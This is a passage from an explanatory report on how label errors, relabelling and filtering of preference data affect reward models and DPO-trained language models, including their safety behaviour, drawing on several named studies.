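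| Stereotype defects | Untested | Untested | Untested | Missed: no tool clearly better than flagging everything on CrowS-Pairs (Fan and colleagues) | Mostly missed: GPT-4 caught about four in ten on CrowS-Pairs (Fan and colleagues) | Untested |

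## What cleaning or enlarging the data does to the trained model

Removing bad items from a dataset is worthwhile only if it improves the model trained on the rest. A clear test changes either the quality of the data or the number of items and keeps the other the same. Many published comparisons change both, because filtering also makes a dataset smaller.

### Flipping labels on purpose

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* lowered only the quality of the data, by swapping the chosen and rejected replies in a random share of pairs, and then trained reward models on the result. The table gives each model's accuracy with 30% of the labels flipped, as a percentage of the best accuracy the same model reached on that dataset. The LMSYS dataset consists of people's votes between chatbots.

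| Dataset | OPT 350M | TinyLlama 1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |

The paper describes performance as unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are wrong, but at 30% the models had already lost 5% to 21% of their accuracy. These percentages understate the losses, because a model that guesses is right half the time. If a reward model's best accuracy were 70%, guessing would retain 71% of that, and the 78.9% retained by Llama 2 on HH-RLHF would mean an accuracy of about 55%.

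The (1 − 2ρ)² rule implies that flipping 30% of the labels should do about as much damage as deleting 84% of the pairs. When the researchers trained on fractions of each dataset, 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of the full accuracy, so the rule predicts an accuracy loss of roughly 5% on that dataset. The actual losses were 7% to 21%. Wrong labels seem to have done more harm than missing ones, perhaps because the models memorised some of the wrong labels.

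#### Why accuracy can hold while confidence falls

As the flip rate rose, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. Suppose a share p of workers would prefer the better of two replies. Flipping a random share ρ of the labels changes the share in its favour to

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p.

If p is 90% and ρ is 30%, the best prediction falls from 90% to 66%. Accuracy doesn't change, because it depends only on the ranking and the same reply still ranks first.

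The table shows the score gap that best fits the labels in three cases.

| Share of workers who prefer the better reply | Gap with no flips | Gap with 10% flipped | Gap with 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

With limited data, the loss of accuracy comes mainly from close pairs. Flipping 30% of the labels turns a 60% preference into a 54% one, which takes about six times as many examples to distinguish from an even split. Flipping also compresses large gaps more than small ones. Without flips, the gap in the top row is 11 times the gap in the bottom row, but with 30% flipped it is only five times as large. A reward model trained on noisy labels may therefore correctly rank a serious harm below a minor one, but with too little difference between their scores.

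Noise even improved calibration error, the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. When the researchers flipped 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, the calibration error of a model trained on it fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The model trained on the original labels had been overconfident on the test pairs, which came from other sources. But a model can have no calibration error and still be useless, for example if it gives every pair a probability of 50%.

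### Flipped labels in safety training

Two papers from 2026 tested how flipped labels affect safety training with DPO, which has no separate reward model. *CompassDPO* (2026) flips up to 30% of the labels in a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF and tests the trained models on clean data. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) tests flip rates up to 40%. In both, ordinary DPO got markedly worse as the flip rate rose. Versions with a general correction for noise declined more slowly but were still considerably worse at high flip rates.

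DPO may be more sensitive than a reward model because its score gaps are shifts in the assistant's own probabilities. If the best-fitting gap shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66, a reward model can still rank the replies correctly, but a model trained with DPO moves much less towards the safe reply. The studies' results are also not directly comparable, because the DPO papers report win rates or successful attacks, which depend on what the model writes, while a reward model's accuracy depends only on ranking.

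Both papers propose new training methods, so the researchers had a reason to choose tests that ordinary DPO handles badly. The most robust method in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* relies on an external reward model that was not trained on the flipped labels. A developer who has only noisy labels does not have such a model.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for reward models. The researchers corrupted the labels in HelpSteer2, a general preference dataset, and tested the trained models on RewardBench, which has comparisons with known answers. Accuracy on the safety comparisons stayed between 74.3% and 89.5% under every kind of noise except completely random labels. The paper suggests that safety preferences have a clearer signal. That may be true of the test pairs, but a model that easily tells a plain refusal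 from a bomb recipe can still do badly on borderline requests.

Human errors also concentrate on borderline requests, whereas the random flips in these experiments affected easy and hard pairs equally. The same number of human errors may therefore do more damage to a model's judgement of difficult cases than the flips did.

### Correcting labels with a model trained on them

Xu and colleagues tried to improve the labels instead. They trained a reward model on all the human labels in HH-RLHF, then flipped the 25% of labels that its scores contradicted. They did the same with a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, where they flipped 20%. For each dataset, they then used DPO to train one language model on the original labels and another on the same pairs after the flips.

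An AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared each model's replies with those of the same model before DPO. Flipping the labels raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries. With about 4,000 test prompts, chance could produce a difference of about two points, so the 0.8-point gain on the summaries may be noise.

The gain on HH-RLHF is larger, but another result casts some doubt on it. Xu and colleagues also trained models on the same pairs with labels from other sources. One source was their own method, RLTHF, which starts with GPT-4o's labels and uses a reward model to choose which pairs people should relabel.

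| Source of the labels | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% |
| Original workers | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for a random 6% of pairs | 52.5% |
| Workers, after flipping | 55.7% |
| RLTHF, with human labels for a chosen 6% of pairs | 58.1% |

GPT-4o's labels matched the flipped human labels for about three quarters of pairs. Replacing a random 6% of them would therefore change only about 1.5% of the labels, yet the win rate rose by 3.3 points, probably too much for so small a change to have caused. Win rates may vary by several points from one training run to the next, in which case some of the 4.7-point gain from flipping could also be chance.

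#### The circularity

A reward model can correct some random errors in its own training data, but its scores also contradict sincere minority preferences. If 75% of workers prefer one reply and 25% prefer the other, flipping the minority's labels makes the preference look unanimous. DPO then pushes the language model further towards the popular reply. Some of the higher win rate after relabelling may come from this stronger push rather than from corrected mistakes. Comparing the result with a model trained harder on the original labels would help to separate the two effects.

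As with other filters for wrong labels, when most workers make the same mistake, the reward model flips the labels that were right. A higher win rate doesn't rule this out, because the AI judge may share the crowd's preference. Xu and colleagues take the gain as evidence that flipping corrected more labels than it damaged, but they don't report having people reread the flipped pairs to check.

The later experiments are also circular, because they treat the flipped labels as the truth and take RLTHF's "human" labels from the same set. Reward models trained on RLTHF's labels reached 91.8% accuracy on HH-RLHF when measured against the flipped labels, although Anthropic's researchers and workers had agreed only about 63% of the time. Labels that one reward model has made consistent are presumably easier for another to predict. The claim that RLTHF matches full human labelling with 6% to 7% of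 the work therefore depends on a standard that no person set directly.

In the same paper, Xu and colleagues started from labels by GPT-4o mini and ran five rounds of correction on HH-RLHF. Without any human labels, accuracy hardly changed (75.0% to 75.7%). With human labels for about 5% of the whole dataset over the five rounds, it reached 87.7%. Self-correction probably failed because one language model's mistakes are consistent. A reward model trained on its labels learns those mistakes, so its scores rarely contradict them.

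### More pairs from the same source

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* also tests the effect of quantity alone, by training on samples of different sizes from the same dataset. Extra pairs helped most on PKU-SafeRLHF, where each doubling raised accuracy on held-out pairs from that dataset by an average of 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the base model. On every dataset, larger models gained less from each doubling.

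On RewardBench, extra pairs often brought no improvement and sometimes made the reward model worse. The researchers report that training on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, apparently because of the safety questions, where PKU-SafeRLHF was ahead at every size. Having 14 times as many pairs did not make up for HH-RLHF's pairs being less suitable. Because the two samples differ in source as well as size, the comparison does not show that using fewer pairs helped.

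A developer can also combine data from many sources. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on each of about 40 public preference datasets and another on all of them together. The model trained on the combined data averaged 68.9 across seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 of the best model trained on a single dataset. The model trained on the harmlessness and red-team part of HH-RLHF scored lowest, at 44.8. On a benchmark of ordinary human preferences, it agreed with people only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

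Most of the benchmarks test helpfulness, knowledge, mathematics or code, so this low score does not measure safety. It is still consistent with the audit of HH-RLHF, because a model that learns to prefer the evasive or confused replies common in the red-team data will choose badly when the question is harmless. Adding more pairs of the same kind would not correct that preference.

### Curating 40 million pairs

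For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. In the first of two stages, people checked pairs under a detailed protocol, and language models labelled others using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team trained a reward model on the results, looked for kinds of pairs it got wrong, and selected more of them for the next round. After eight rounds, this stage had produced about a million pairs.

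The second stage was automatic. The team trained a separate "gold" reward model only on pairs that people had verified. The team kept a pair from the large pool if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage.

#### Curated and uncurated growth

Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of growth on an early version with 16 million pairs. The table gives average benchmark scores for the starting data and for the data after the eight rounds of the first stage.

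| Treatment of the pairs | Starting data | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No curation | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Removing bad pairs, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Removing bad pairs, with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Removing or flipping bad pairs, with human guidance | 73.0 | 83.0 |

A model trained with another 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage was no better than one trained on the starting data alone. But curated data brought its largest gains in that stage.

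The curated sets that only remove pairs are smaller than the uncurated set, so they differ from it in quantity as well as quality. They still gave better models, which means the extra pairs in the uncurated set did not make up for their defects. The version that also flips labels recovers many of the discarded pairs, so it comes closer to testing quality alone. It scored 10.8 points higher than no curation.

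These results do not show that buying more crowdsourced labels is useless. Liu and colleagues put all the pairs that people had originally labelled into the first stage, so the 12 million pairs that did not help had labels from other sources, such as language models. The errors in such labels may be more consistent than a crowd's, and consistent errors do not cancel out as the dataset grows.

#### Whether people agree with the filter

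The filter risks the same circularity as RLTHF, so Liu and colleagues asked people to judge random samples of the pairs it kept and flipped. The table shows how often people agreed with each decision, for this filter and for two older reward models used together.

| Filter | Agreement with kept labels | Agreement with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older reward models | 71% | 60% |
| Gold reward model alone | 84% | 88% |
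| Best first-stage model and gold model | 86% | 92% |

At 92% agreement, flipping 100 labels corrects 92 and introduces eight errors, but at 60% it corrects 60 and introduces 40, so most of the changes cancel out. A reward model can therefore be accurate enough to flip labels automatically, but the older ones were not. The gold model probably did better because it learned from labels that people had checked carefully, which contained information missing from the original data. It could still repeat any mistakes those people shared.

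The 14% disagreement rate on kept pairs would mean disagreement on about 3.6 million of the final 26 million. Reasonable people presumably differ on some of these. Liu and colleagues do not give the sample sizes, so the precision of these percentages is unknown.

#### How people checked the labels

How annotators checked the data made a large difference to the trained model. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators check three similar sets of pairs in different ways, then added each set to starting data that gave a model score of 71.0. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two replies, as in much crowdwork. It rose by 1.1 when they also saw a description of the task and what a good reply should contain, and by 3.2 with the full protocol, which allowed search engines and other tools.

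The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4-point gain could be due to chance. The full protocol's gain is too large to explain that way. Search engines would help with shared errors that extra votes don't fix, such as a preference for links that nobody has opened.

Fewer than 20 annotators did this work over about nine months. Together they completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, or roughly 100,000 in total, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Liu and colleagues suggest that a developer with $50,000 could buy 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each and 500,000 guided machine labels at $0.05 each. Those two purchases would use the whole budget, so the several million automatically filtered pairs in the same plan, at $0.01 each, would cost extra.

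#### Results on safety

Safety scores also improved. An earlier Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 93.3% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, and the new model of the same size scored 96.7%. On a harder test, in which the model must recognise the most harmless of several replies, an earlier model scored 56.8% and the new one 82.8%. Both the number of pairs and their quality had changed between the two generations, so these gains cannot be credited to curation alone.

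### Smaller, filtered datasets

Filtering can also produce a dataset that is smaller than its best source but trains a better model. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, built UltraMix from five public preference datasets. They used a language model to rate the prompts and a reward model to score the replies. In four of the five datasets, the reward model scored the chosen reply higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs.

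The first filtered dataset kept only pairs with well-written prompts and chosen replies that scored higher than the rejected ones, with duplicates removed. It had 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. Models trained on it scored slightly higher on average across 14 benchmarks but did worse at writing code and following instructions, because the filter had removed too many examples of some tasks.

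To fix this, Djuhera and colleagues added 17,000 pairs about mathematics and code, then 3,000 that required reasoning or following instructions. The prompts in those 3,000 pairs were of only average quality, so the original filter would have rejected them. The table gives average scores for two of the eight models they tested.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
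| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final version of UltraMix beat TuluDPO on all eight models with 30% fewer pairs. However, size, quality and the mixture of tasks all changed together, and UltraMix draws on four datasets besides TuluDPO. The result therefore cannot show how much TuluDPO would have improved if the researchers had only removed its bad pairs.

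None of the 14 benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, but the difficulty with the first version could easily arise in safety data. A filter that removes badly written prompts may also remove attacks with misspellings or slang. This would raise the average quality but leave fewer training examples of how some people write harmful requests.

#### Keeping the clearest comparisons

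Another approach is to keep only pairs in which one reply is clearly better. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a language model turns each instruction into a list of yes-or-no requirements and scores both replies against them. The researchers then keep the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one requirement, reasoning that similar replies teach the model being trained little.

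DPO on these pairs raised the share of test prompts on which Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct met every requirement from 71.4% to 75.3%. When a Skywork reward model chose the better replies, and the researchers again kept the 40% of pairs with the largest differences, the share fell to 69.5%. Both versions discarded the same proportion of pairs, so having less data cannot alone explain the checklist's advantage. But the versions differed in which pairs they kept as well as in their labels, and the comparison does not show how much discarding 60% helped.

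*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* contains a better-controlled test of a similar idea. The researchers trained reward models on pairs of replies that clearly differed in content, and compared them with models trained on random samples of the same size. Selecting pairs this way helped the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, but made little difference to those with a billion or more. Two replies can differ greatly in content and be equally good, so this test does not settle whether filtering by quality differences works.

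Checklists are also a poor way to select safety data. On RewardBench's safety comparisons, checklist scores identified the better reply 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for the Skywork reward model. The paper warns that the method is no substitute for safety training. A checklist based on the user's request would tend to reward a complete answer, even if the request was dangerous.

There is less evidence about how filters designed for safety data affect the trained model. The main experiments by Kumar and colleagues, for example, do not show whether their cleaning helped. A useful test would be to train one model on their 10,931 clean pairs, another on the same number of random pairs from the original data, and a third on all 92,840 original pairs. Comparing the first two would show the effect of quality, and comparing the first and third would show whether the extra pairs made up for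 their defects.

### Which defects more data dilutes

More data has a different effect on each defect. In what follows, "more data" means more items from similar workers under the same instructions.

Collecting more data reduces the effect of random label errors on accuracy, because the correct ranking becomes easier to learn even though the share of wrong labels stays the same. The errors also shrink the gaps between the model's scores, and more data with the same error rate does not restore those gaps.

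More data reinforces label errors that workers share. If 70% of workers prefer the wrong reply to a certain kind of attack, most of the labels in a set of three such pairs will still be right 22% of the time. With 101 pairs, that will almost never happen, so the model learns the wrong preference more reliably.

Collecting more data doesn't change the share of chosen replies that are harmful. If the developer trains the language model to imitate chosen replies, the additional harmful examples also reinforce harmful behavior. A reward model may benefit from the extra pairs if enough of them contrast a harmful reply with an acceptable one.

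More data usually dilutes the effect of invalid items. A reward model always gives two identical replies the same score, so it learns nothing from comparing them and the pair only wastes money. Garbled items with arbitrary labels act like random errors. But if workers regularly choose nonsense because the other reply is harmful, the model can learn to prefer nonsense, and more such pairs strengthen that preference.

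Near-duplicates remain a problem in a larger dataset if the same workers keep using templates. Combining public datasets can even add copies. Djuhera and colleagues, for example, found that TuluDPO overlapped substantially with UltraFeedback. Original items from new writers would reduce the near-duplicates' share of the data.

More data does not weaken annotation artifacts. In Le Bras and colleagues' experiments, training on six times as many SNLI items slightly raised RoBERTa's accuracy when given only the hypothesis. Changing the workers' task reduces artifacts more, since workers who wrote examples to fool a live model for 20 rounds left fewer of them.

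More data probably leaves a model's stereotypes as strong on average but strengthens those about rarely mentioned groups. If workers keep linking women with gossip at the same rate, the association stays equally strong at any dataset size. A link that appears only twice in a small dataset may be too rare for a model to learn, but it would appear about 200 times in a dataset 100 times as large. None of the experiments described here measured this directly.
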